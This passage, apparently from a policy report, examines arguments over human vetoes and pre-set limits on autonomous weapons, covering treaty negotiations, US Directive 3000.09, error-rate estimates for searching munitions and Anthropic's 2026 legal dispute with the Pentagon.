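2. The programmers are not responsible for a choice that they could not predict, particularly if they warned that the system might attack the wrong targets.
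3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the orders did not determine.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because nothing that people do to it would count as punishment.
5. Nobody is responsible, so using the weapon is unjust.

Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow used it to argue against deploying such weapons at all, but it also supports a veto, because a person who approves each attack can be held responsible for it. Governments accept at least part of this reasoning. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2022) describes it as undisputed that humans must retain responsibility, because machines cannot be held accountable for violations. Sri Lanka's delegate told the GGE that liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, which would be hard to attribute to a commander whose control was purely technical.

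The responsibility gap may be narrower than Sparrow thought. The ICRC points out that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. The state also answers for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court can convict an individual. If a munition hits a lorry full of refugees and the commander knew that refugees were using the road, the commander is responsible for launching it. If the commander had no reason to expect them, a court might well treat the deaths as an accident, as it might if a shell had gone astray. Sparrow's argument is more convincing for a system whose behaviour even a careful commander could not foresee, for instance because it keeps learning after activation. The ICRC wants a ban on such unpredictable weapons.

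A veto can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with little practice, after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

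An officer supervising a ship's gun could end up in the same position. If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile and the officer has three seconds to stop it, investigators can truthfully report that a person had the power to intervene. The designers who allowed only three seconds, and the commander who ordered automatic mode near a civilian air route, may then escape scrutiny. Such a veto exposes the officer to blame without giving them much control. For victims, it may be worse than an openly autonomous system, because an inquiry into such a system would have to start with the people who built and activated it.

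Supporters can answer with Sharkey's other conditions. If the operator knew the area, had time to think and could stop the weapon, it is fair to hold her responsible for what she approved. Otherwise, responsibility should move to whoever put her in that position, such as a commander who gave her more munitions than she could follow. A treaty could state this expressly. It would also have to identify who holds the veto. Belgium noticed in September that the draft would have let any human, including someone working for the manufacturer, authorise a substantial change to a weapon's mission, and asked that the authorisation come from a human operating the system.

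### Escalation between fast systems

The other three arguments concern the people whom a particular attack might kill. The argument from escalation concerns a war that neither government intended to start or widen. The ICRC lists escalation among the risks of losing human control, and the physicist Jürgen Altmann, also a founder of ICRAC, had warned in 2004 that fast autonomous weapons on both sides would create strong pressure to attack quickly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), he and the political scientist Frank Sauer developed the argument further. In outline:

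1. When rival forces both use autonomous weapons, each side's systems will react to the other's within seconds or less.
2. Neither side can test its software against the enemy's, so neither can predict how the two will interact.
3. A false alarm or a software error could therefore set off an exchange of fire before anyone had checked what was happening.
4. A person must be able to interrupt the sequence before it becomes a war.

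The usual comparison is with financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of the loss. Writers on the subject often cite Stanislav Petrov as an example of a person interrupting such a sequence. He was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the report to be a false alarm and told his superiors so.

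Neither example shows that the power to abort an attack would be enough. In 2010, an automatic safeguard halted the fall in a key futures market by pausing trading for five seconds, and it acted faster than any supervisor could have. Petrov had minutes to act, and no weapon would fire unless somebody ordered it. Both cases support using a process that stops by itself until a person restarts it. In a weapon, that means an approval gate or a limit on the number of attacks.

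The need for human approval also varies with the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile does not strike the other side's territory or crews, and the ship might be lost if the gun waited for approval. The risk of escalation is greater with munitions that can attack an enemy's radars, ships or vehicles, because the enemy may retaliate with a larger attack. A rule meant to prevent escalation could exempt the gun and require a person to approve the first strike on another state's forces.

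According to the USCCB guide, Pope Leo has a different worry about escalation, which is that people will resort to force more readily when technology lets them attack without seeing a human face. A veto over individual attacks would do little to address this, because leaders decide to go to war before any operator has a target to approve.

If only one side had an approval gate, the pause could still break the chain of reactions, but that side would lose time if the attack were real. Each side therefore has a reason to remove its own gate unless it trusts the other to keep one. A government persuaded by the legal or moral argument can adopt a veto by itself, but one that fears accidental escalation needs its rivals to be bound as well, and would want a way to verify that they complied.

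## The case for limiting a weapon's effects instead of supervising every step

Some supporters of a binding treaty would limit what a weapon can hit, where, for how long and how many times, rather than require a human veto at every stage. People can set most of these limits before launch. The ICRC is the best-known advocate of this approach. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the GGE in September 2026 that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

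The delegate based this on existing rules, under which people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. A gun crew cannot steer a shell, but it knows roughly where the shell will land and how far the fragments will fly, so it can choose a lawful time and place to fire. The user of an autonomous munition knows less, because the munition finds its own target. The ICRC therefore wants the user to limit the possible strikes to lawful ones.

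Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all said that direct control is not always necessary, according to Varella (2025), *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France also stressed the early phases, but said some situations would call for more direct control during use, for example to deactivate the weapon. But not all of these governments want binding limits. Australia told the GGE in September that it could not support wording that required the listed measures in all circumstances.

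### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

The ICRC proposes a treaty with two tiers. The first bans two kinds of autonomous weapon outright, and the second restricts all the others.

One ban covers unpredictable weapons, those whose behavior users cannot understand, predict and explain. Likely examples are weapons that keep learning after activation and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody programmed. A user who does not know what might trigger a strike cannot judge whether every possible strike would be lawful.

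The other ban covers weapons that target people. A person's legal status can change within seconds, and the signs are hard to reduce to sensor readings. Software may have trouble distinguishing a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands to surrender from one who is about to shoulder his rifle and fire. Limiting the weapon to a shorter search or a smaller area would not solve this problem. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a clause banning weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, and any others whose target profile represents people.

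The table applies the second tier to the two example weapons.

| Limit | Loitering munition | Ship's air-defence gun |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | Incoming missiles already qualify |
| Duration | The search ends after a set time | The crew switches off automatic mode when the threat has passed |
| Area | The munition stays inside a marked box | The gun fires only within a set range and sector |
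| Number of engagements | A group of munitions makes a set number of attacks, then waits for a person | The gun engages a set number of missiles, then waits for the crew |
| Situation | No civilians or civilian objects are present | The ship is away from civilian sea and air routes |
| Supervision | An operator can intervene where feasible; otherwise the munition disables itself | An officer watches and can stop the firing |

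The last row includes an abort only where one is feasible, so a munition without a radio link could still be lawful if it met the other limits and could disable itself.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) goes further and argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible user would keep it away from construction sites, or send it into farmland only at night, when tanks are likely to be out and farm vehicles are not. In Wood's view, the user's choice of time, place and target profile makes the weapon an extension of the user's will. His argument assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn during the mission.

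### Why it matters that a target is military by nature

Under IHL, an object can become a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A bus that carries soldiers to the front qualifies by use, but only while the army is using it.

Suppose an operator launches a munition at noon against such a bus, and the munition locates it an hour later, when it is taking civilians home. The operator's judgement was correct at noon, but the strike would still hit a civilian object. Only a check just before the strike could reveal that the bus's use had changed. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective an hour later, so a late veto would rarely be needed for this reason.

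Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to recognise the sonar signature, shape and movement of an enemy submarine. But a weapon that targets utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

This limit reduces the need for a late veto but does not remove it, because a tank may be standing next to a block of flats, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The limit would also have a military drawback, because armies could no longer send autonomous munitions to hunt for ordinary lorries carrying enemy supplies. The GGE's draft of December 2025 contained the limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. In August and again at the September session, the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

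### How the limits change the expected number of mistakes

Military engineers have a simple way to estimate how often a searching munition will pick the wrong target. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplies the density of objects that could fool the software by the chance that it mistakes one of them for a target. This gives a rate of false attacks per square kilometre. The expected number of wrong matches is therefore:

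*area searched × lookalikes per square kilometre × chance of misidentifying each one*

The area searched is the width of the strip that the sensor scans, multiplied by the munition's speed and the search time.

In a hypothetical example, the munition that hunts for army lorries flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 500 metres wide, so it covers 25 square kilometres in half an hour. If there are two similar-looking civilian lorries per square kilometre, it passes about 50 of them. If it mistakes one in 100 for an army lorry, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.5. If false targets are scattered at random (a Poisson distribution), as Jacques assumes, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

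The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Area searched (km²) | Lookalikes per km² | Misidentified | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Search lasts an hour | 50 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Search box of 5 km² | 5 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Heavy traffic | 25 | 20 | 1 in 100 | 5 | 99% |
| Poor visibility | 25 | 2 | 5 in 100 | 2.5 | 92% |
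| Profile for tanks, with few lookalikes | 25 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.025 | 2% |

These figures count the wrong matches the munition would make if it kept searching without attacking. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, and it may find a real target first, so the actual risk of a wrong strike is somewhat lower.

Restricting the target type has the largest effect in this example because tanks have few civilian lookalikes. Location also matters a great deal. Jacques notes that a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one searching for a command van near a motorway junction.

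How much the time limit reduces risk also depends on the area the munition is allowed to search. If the vehicles in a small box are parked, searching longer adds little risk once the munition has covered the box. If the box contains a busy road, new lorries keep arriving, and the risk rises for as long as the munition stays in the air.

Armies have their own reason to avoid false attacks, because each one wastes a munition. In Jacques's example of a munition searching 50 square kilometres for a single target, the chance of success starts to fall quickly once there is more than one false attack per 100 square kilometres. The lorry-hunting munition above has twice that rate.

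Planners can also make the software more cautious, though it will then miss more targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated this tradeoff for one hypothetical munition. The setting that gave it the best chance of attacking its target, about 54%, also gave it a 32% chance of attacking something else. When they limited the risk of a false attack to 20%, the chance of attacking the target fell only to 48%. A state could accept a limit like that without giving up much military value, at least with a sensor as good as the one they assumed.

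### A cap on engagements

All these estimates depend on knowing the traffic and the error rate. A planner may rely on an old traffic survey, or the enemy may start using a lorry that looks like a popular civilian model. Errors can also repeat across a group of munitions, because those running the same software are likely to misidentify the same vehicle.

A cap on engagements limits the damage even when the estimates are wrong. Suppose an officer launches ten munitions with one authorisation, and each searches its own 25 square kilometres. If there are no army lorries in the area, the starting case implies about four strikes on civilian lorries. If traffic is ten times heavier than the officer thought, nearly all ten munitions will probably hit a civilian lorry. A cap of three engagements before reauthorisation would limit wrong strikes to three in either case.

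Norway made this argument in September when it asked the chair to restore the cap. According to the UN transcript, its delegate accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the text to give concrete guidance. The delegate called reauthorisation a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended before activation.

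A cap on the number of attacks, unlike an approval gate for each one, does not need a working link to the officer during each dive. If the munitions have used up their three attacks and cannot reach the officer, the remaining munitions do not attack. All the munitions have to share a running count, which is difficult under jamming, but the officer could avoid this problem by launching only three at a time.

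The cap limits the number of strikes, but a single strike on a lorry full of refugees could kill dozens of people. The cap also helps only if the officer finds out what the first three munitions hit, because reauthorising without checking allows another three mistakes.

The right number also depends on the weapon. If a ship's gun stopped after shooting down three missiles, a fourth could sink the ship. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the GGE's measures set no specific thresholds, which lets states adapt them to each weapon. But a state could also set a cap so high that it never took effect, unless the treaty required the state to justify the number.

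### Control spread across the armed forces

Limits set in advance also fit the way armed forces already divide decisions. The researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a typical air strike in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that does not represent the organisation's position. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot receives the coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon, flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer indicates the right moment. The satellite-guided bomb then steers itself to the coordinates.

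The pilot will probably never see the compound, and doesn't gather intelligence about it or analyse the law at any point in the targeting cycle. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, most of whom act long before anyone releases a weapon. She made the same case in a 2019 journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*. On this view, a treaty that covers only the operator leaves out most of the human control. Giving this pilot a veto at every step would add little, because the pilot has hardly any information to base it on.

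The comparison with an autonomous munition is limited because everyone who approved the air strike was considering a particular compound, while nobody has considered the particular lorry that a munition finds. Distributed control can improve the limits on the munition's search, but it does not provide a human judgement about that lorry.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing meaningful human control with a looser relationship. They draw on mission command, a military philosophy in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under "meaningful human command", the subordinate can be a machine. They argue that direct control would cancel out the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that existing military rules and doctrine can ensure accountability for the unit as a whole.

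Their main example is a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim is to get the soldier to a surgeon.

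That is sensible for an ambulance but dangerous for a weapon whose lawfulness depends on its limits. If a munition lost contact and extended its search to the next valley because its commander wanted enemy lorries destroyed, it would enter an area that nobody had checked for civilians. The ICRC's approach therefore needs limits that the machine cannot relax, whatever it infers about the commander's wishes. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to give a machine firm limits while leaving it enough freedom to adapt.

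### When circumstances change after launch

The main objection to relying on limits is that they can go out of date. Varella reports that Human Rights Watch told the 2025 consultation that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Its example was proportionality, since the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. The ICRC itself says there is a significant risk that changes in the situation will invalidate the judgements made when the weapon was activated, especially in or near cities.

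This approach sets limits strict enough that little can change during the search. If there is a 10% chance in any given hour that civilians will enter an empty search area, the chance is about 3% for a 20-minute search and 47% for a six-hour one. A smaller area reduces the risk further, and restricting the weapon to tanks makes it less likely to attack the civilians' vehicles if they do arrive.

This answer is more convincing for a remote stretch of desert than for a battle near a town. Civilians often move because of the fighting, so the risk to them may be highest in the minutes after an attack begins. Ireland suggested at the 2025 consultation that weapons might need less direct control in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, than in cities. Human Rights Watch replied that weapons tend to spread and be misused once they exist, so a munition meant for the desert may end up over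 a town.

Limits also do not help an operator act on new information. If a reconnaissance drone spots refugees five minutes into a 20-minute search, a munition that accepts no commands will keep searching for another 15 minutes. The ICRC calls for supervision to address such cases, and says that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

As another safeguard, Finland suggested in September that the weapon's own software could call off an attack after a person no longer can. That might work if the software detects a change, such as a bus driving up beside the tank. It would not help if the software has mistaken a civilian lorry for an army one, because it would still classify the lorry as a target.

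Limits set in software are easier to remove than limits built into the hardware. A munition with one warhead and a 20-minute battery keeps those limits whoever launches it, but the search box, the target profile and the cap on engagements are usually software settings that another user could change.

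## The case against a fixed requirement for human control

A treaty that limits a weapon's targets, area and duration still prescribes how armed forces must keep control. Several military powers object to any fixed rule of that kind, though not all for the same reasons. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Russia and India voted against it, Israel and Türkiye abstained, and the United States voted in favour.

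### What each government accepts

Russia is the most comfortable with the phrase "human control". It told the September 2026 preparatory meeting that such control is an important part of complying with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. But it wants each state to choose the form of control, and it sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions. Under a clause written this way, an army could count an abort button, an approval gate or a search area drawn on a map as human control, so the clause would not exclude any of the weapons discussed so far.

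In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The proposed wording describes how a person behaves, regardless of what the weapon can do. A commander who studied the traffic, chose a sensible search area and then launched a munition that nobody could recall would meet the American standard.

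Israel places human judgement even earlier. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the GGE that people can exercise this judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. On this view, an engineer who decides how closely a vehicle must match the target profile is exercising human judgement, perhaps years before the attack. Israel also wanted to change the clause that stops a weapon from altering its mission without human authorisation. Its version would forbid only alterations that violate IHL.

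Türkiye joined the consensus on the 2026 report but stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it said the word "must" in the report only restates obligations each state already has. According to the United Nations transcript, it also understood the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within limits a person authorised beforehand. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

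India, which chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018, objects partly because of timing and access to technology. It has argued that a binding treaty is premature while states disagree about what they would be regulating. In 2014 it told the first CCW meeting on the subject that new controls should not widen the technology gap between states. A country that is still building up its arms industry has reason to fear a rule that takes effect after its rivals have finished their own weapons.

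### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American position in Geneva comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. The directive defines semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons, and its central rule is that people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level can differ between weapons, between missions and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper added that judgement over the use of force means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

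The directive enforces this mainly through senior review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and a similar group must approve it again before fielding. Their checks include the testing, the legal review and whether the design allows for appropriate human judgement. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

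Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, including "fire and forget" missiles;
- supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, if they attack only objects;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

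The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapon programmes through this process. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires interfaces to give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. Operators must be able to halt a supervised weapon, but the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be supervised. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. These requirements are narrower than the general power to override that secondary accounts often describe. The Lieber Institute, for example, writes that commanders and operators must retain the ability to intervene in a system and override it when necessary.

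The closest thing to an override is one of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That would cover a munition that is chasing the wrong kind of vehicle, but not obviously one that is working as designed when refugees climb onto the army lorry it has found.

The directive is also easier to change than a treaty, because the Pentagon can rewrite it unless Congress puts such requirements into law. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Also in June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence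 Defense Act of 2026*, which would make the review and verification of autonomous weapons subject to legal requirements.

### Existing law and the choice of method

Israel argues that IHL prescribes an outcome and leaves the method to the state. In September its delegate asked for a paragraph about the result the law requires, without the decision-making process that leads to it. The delegate added that IHL does not require human determination and that human-machine interaction is only a possible means of complying. The United States argues that the law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, so new definitions would add nothing.

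The argument has some force. Armies have always been free to choose between a shell, a bomb and a sniper, provided the attack is lawful. If a machine checked targets more reliably than a person, a rule requiring a person to check them could lead to more unlawful strikes.

But IHL regulates conduct as well as results. Civilian deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful if the attacker took every feasible precaution, while an attacker who takes none breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. The duties to verify targets, choose suitable means and cancel an attack when necessary all govern how an attack is planned and carried out. Norway's delegate added that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts.

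Israel's amendment on mission changes shows the practical difficulty. It would let a munition that found no lorries in one valley search the next, as long as the change did not violate IHL. Once the munition was in the air, only its software could make that assessment, and people would find out after the strike whether the assessment was correct.

Even if existing law doesn't require a human veto, states can still agree to require one, since the usual purpose of a weapons treaty is to create new obligations. The objecting governments therefore need to show that this requirement would do harm.

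### One rule for very different weapons

One such harm would come from applying the same threshold to every weapon. The Lieber Institute gives the American view that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition in a city. Singapore made the same point when it objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully against missiles arriving within seconds. Canada, which is not among the five governments and regards human judgement as fundamental, shares the worry. It told the GGE that the measures in its draft were neither existing nor cumulative obligations, because the right measures depend on context.

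In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expected weapons to become autonomous in small steps, as engineers automate one function after another to help the operator. A missile that homes in on a chosen ship becomes one that chooses the most valuable ship in a formation, and later one that looks for the formation itself. They argued that no single step is an obvious place to draw a legal line, and that a rule written for today's weapons may fit the next generation badly. They preferred national policies, legal reviews and shared standards that could develop along with the technology.

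A binding rule does not have to treat all weapons alike. Directive 3000.09 already sorts them by function, target and degree of supervision, and a treaty could use similar categories and attach a different form of veto to each. It might require human approval before attacks on vehicles near civilians, for example, and an officer with a stop button for missile defence. States would argue about the boundaries between categories, as American officials do about the directive's.

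Flexible wording also has drawbacks. Bangladesh warned the GGE that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional. Nigeria said that indirect control must not be used to disguise nominal human involvement. If a treaty requires only what is appropriate and the state using the weapon decides what that means, other states will find it hard to show a violation. Categories avoid some of this vagueness but need revision as weapons change.

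### Fighting an enemy that is not bound

The argument that probably weighs most with defence ministries is about losing. The Lieber Institute lists it among three that recur in every American intervention: fixed standards would undermine forces whose adversaries face no such constraints. In outline:

1. Asking a person takes time and usually needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam.
2. Between similar forces, the side that reacts faster and keeps fighting under jamming has an advantage.
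3. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of those may cheat.
4. A state that keeps its promise may therefore lose to one that made none or broke it.

Two hypothetical armies have 100 loitering munitions each. Only one needs an operator's approval for every dive. If jamming cuts the link to half of each army's munitions, that army can attack with only 50, while the other can still attack with all 100.

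Governments are planning for such fights. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports the speech and an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Anderson and Waxman thought states were unlikely to keep to a ban once autonomous weapons offered a clear advantage.

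How much a state would lose depends on the kind of veto. In the example, all of the loss comes from requiring a person to approve each attack. The power to abort adds no delay unless someone uses it, although the weapon still needs instructions for when the communications link fails. Limits on the search area or the number of attacks work without a link, and the army loses only the targets beyond those limits. The argument is therefore strong against a duty to approve every attack but weak against a duty to set limits before launch.

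It also assumes that the rival stays outside the treaty. If both armies in the example needed approval, both would have 50 munitions and neither would have gained an advantage. Drafters could bring the rule into force only once certain military powers had joined, or release members from it when they fight a state that has not. These provisions would reduce the military disadvantage of keeping the promise, but they would not help against a rival that joins and cheats, and software settings are easy to hide.

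The five governments would also value the same bargain differently because of their relative positions. A state that leads in autonomy would lose an advantage over weaker opponents even if everyone complied. A state that is behind might gain from a rule that slowed the leaders, unless the rule also kept it from catching up. India has said it fears something close to that.

### Whether machines would harm fewer civilians

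Russia told the preparatory meeting that these weapons have big advantages that can significantly reduce harm. The U.S. government's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, presents achieving humanitarian benefits as one of the main challenges the technology poses. A 2018 American paper listed ways these benefits might arise: munitions could disable themselves if they miss, sensors could warn of civilians nearby, and uncrewed systems could reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence.

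The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the argument its fullest form in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He started from how soldiers behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need, and fewer than half said that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin gave several reasons why a robot might do better:

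- It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.
- It feels no fear or anger, and it does not take revenge for a dead friend.
- It can combine more information than a person under stress, and it is less inclined to ignore whatever contradicts its expectations.

When a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night, a frightened soldier has seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and may shoot a family. A robot could wait until the car reached the barrier, because a bomb would at worst destroy the robot.

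Arkin also designed a software component, which he called an ethical governor, that sits between the part of the robot that proposes attacks and the weapon. The software can veto any attack, and allows one only if no encoded prohibition forbids it and the rules of engagement require it. Anderson and Waxman concluded that a ban might be morally wrong if such systems spared people whom human soldiers would have killed.

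Whether they would is an empirical question, and armed forces have not published the data to settle it. Arkin himself was willing to support a moratorium until autonomous weapons could match or exceed the conduct of human soldiers. His governor also depends on perception. If the sensors classify a milk lorry as an army truck, the governor can apply its rules correctly and still authorise an attack on the wrong vehicle. Many of his cases, including the checkpoint, involve weapons that use force against people, and the ICRC wants to ban such weapons entirely.

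Even if Arkin is right about soldiers, that does not count against a veto. His comparison is between a machine and a person fighting alone, but a treaty requiring a veto would lead to a machine with a person who can stop it. Suppose the software would carry out 100 strikes, 4 of them on civilians by mistake. If the operator catches half of those mistakes, 2 remain. In general, the number of wrong strikes is

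*mistakes the software would make × (1 − share that the operator catches)*

which can never exceed the number that the software would have made alone. The operator may also stop some lawful strikes, say 10 of the other 96. That costs the army targets, but it does not directly kill any civilians.

The calculation has exceptions. Stopping a ship's gun by mistake could let a missile through, and a commander who trusts the operator to catch errors may launch in riskier places. A hurried or bored operator may catch almost no mistakes, as reporting on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza suggests, and the veto then adds delay but little protection. A person who can also order attacks that the software would refuse may bring back the human failings that worried Arkin. A treaty could avoid this last problem by requiring only the power to stop an attack.

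### A supplier sets its own limit

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to keep a contractual prohibition on "lethal autonomous warfare" that no treaty contains. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its language model, Claude, since 2024. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of them as undisputed. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

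Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), emphasised his support for using AI in national defence. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI is not reliable enough to power them. The company offered to work with the department on improving its reliability.

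The department described the restrictions as a veto. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the designation.

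This veto differed from the one discussed in Geneva. Anthropic's terms ruled out a type of use in advance but gave no one a way to stop a particular attack. The California court found that the limit was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said Anthropic had wanted an approval role. He based this on its leaders' suggestion in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

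The designation rested on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused a law aimed at sabotage by an adversary. The court also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, which covers technology that someone might "manipulate", even without a hostile motive. The majority accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain uses was itself manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest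 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under that statute, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

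Even an undisputed contract would have been a weak substitute for a treaty, which would bind the government whichever company supplied the software. The contract covered one company's software, the company could not see whether the customer was complying, and the customer could switch to another supplier. The Lieber Institute notes that OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The appeals court's ruling also makes it riskier for a company to insist on its terms. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

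## Whether a person has the time and the link to intervene

Singapore gave the most concrete objection to the continuous veto that Ireland's wording implied. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate described a hypothetical air-defence system facing threats that would arrive within seconds. A person probably could not think fast enough to intervene meaningfully. The delegate also thought constant human control contradicted the notion of autonomy.

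Phalanx counts against the second point, because it works autonomously even though an officer can stop it. The first point depends on how many seconds are available and how many the equipment takes up.

### The seconds available to a ship

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden from a ship's radar until it comes over the horizon. The distance to the radar horizon in kilometres is about

*4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

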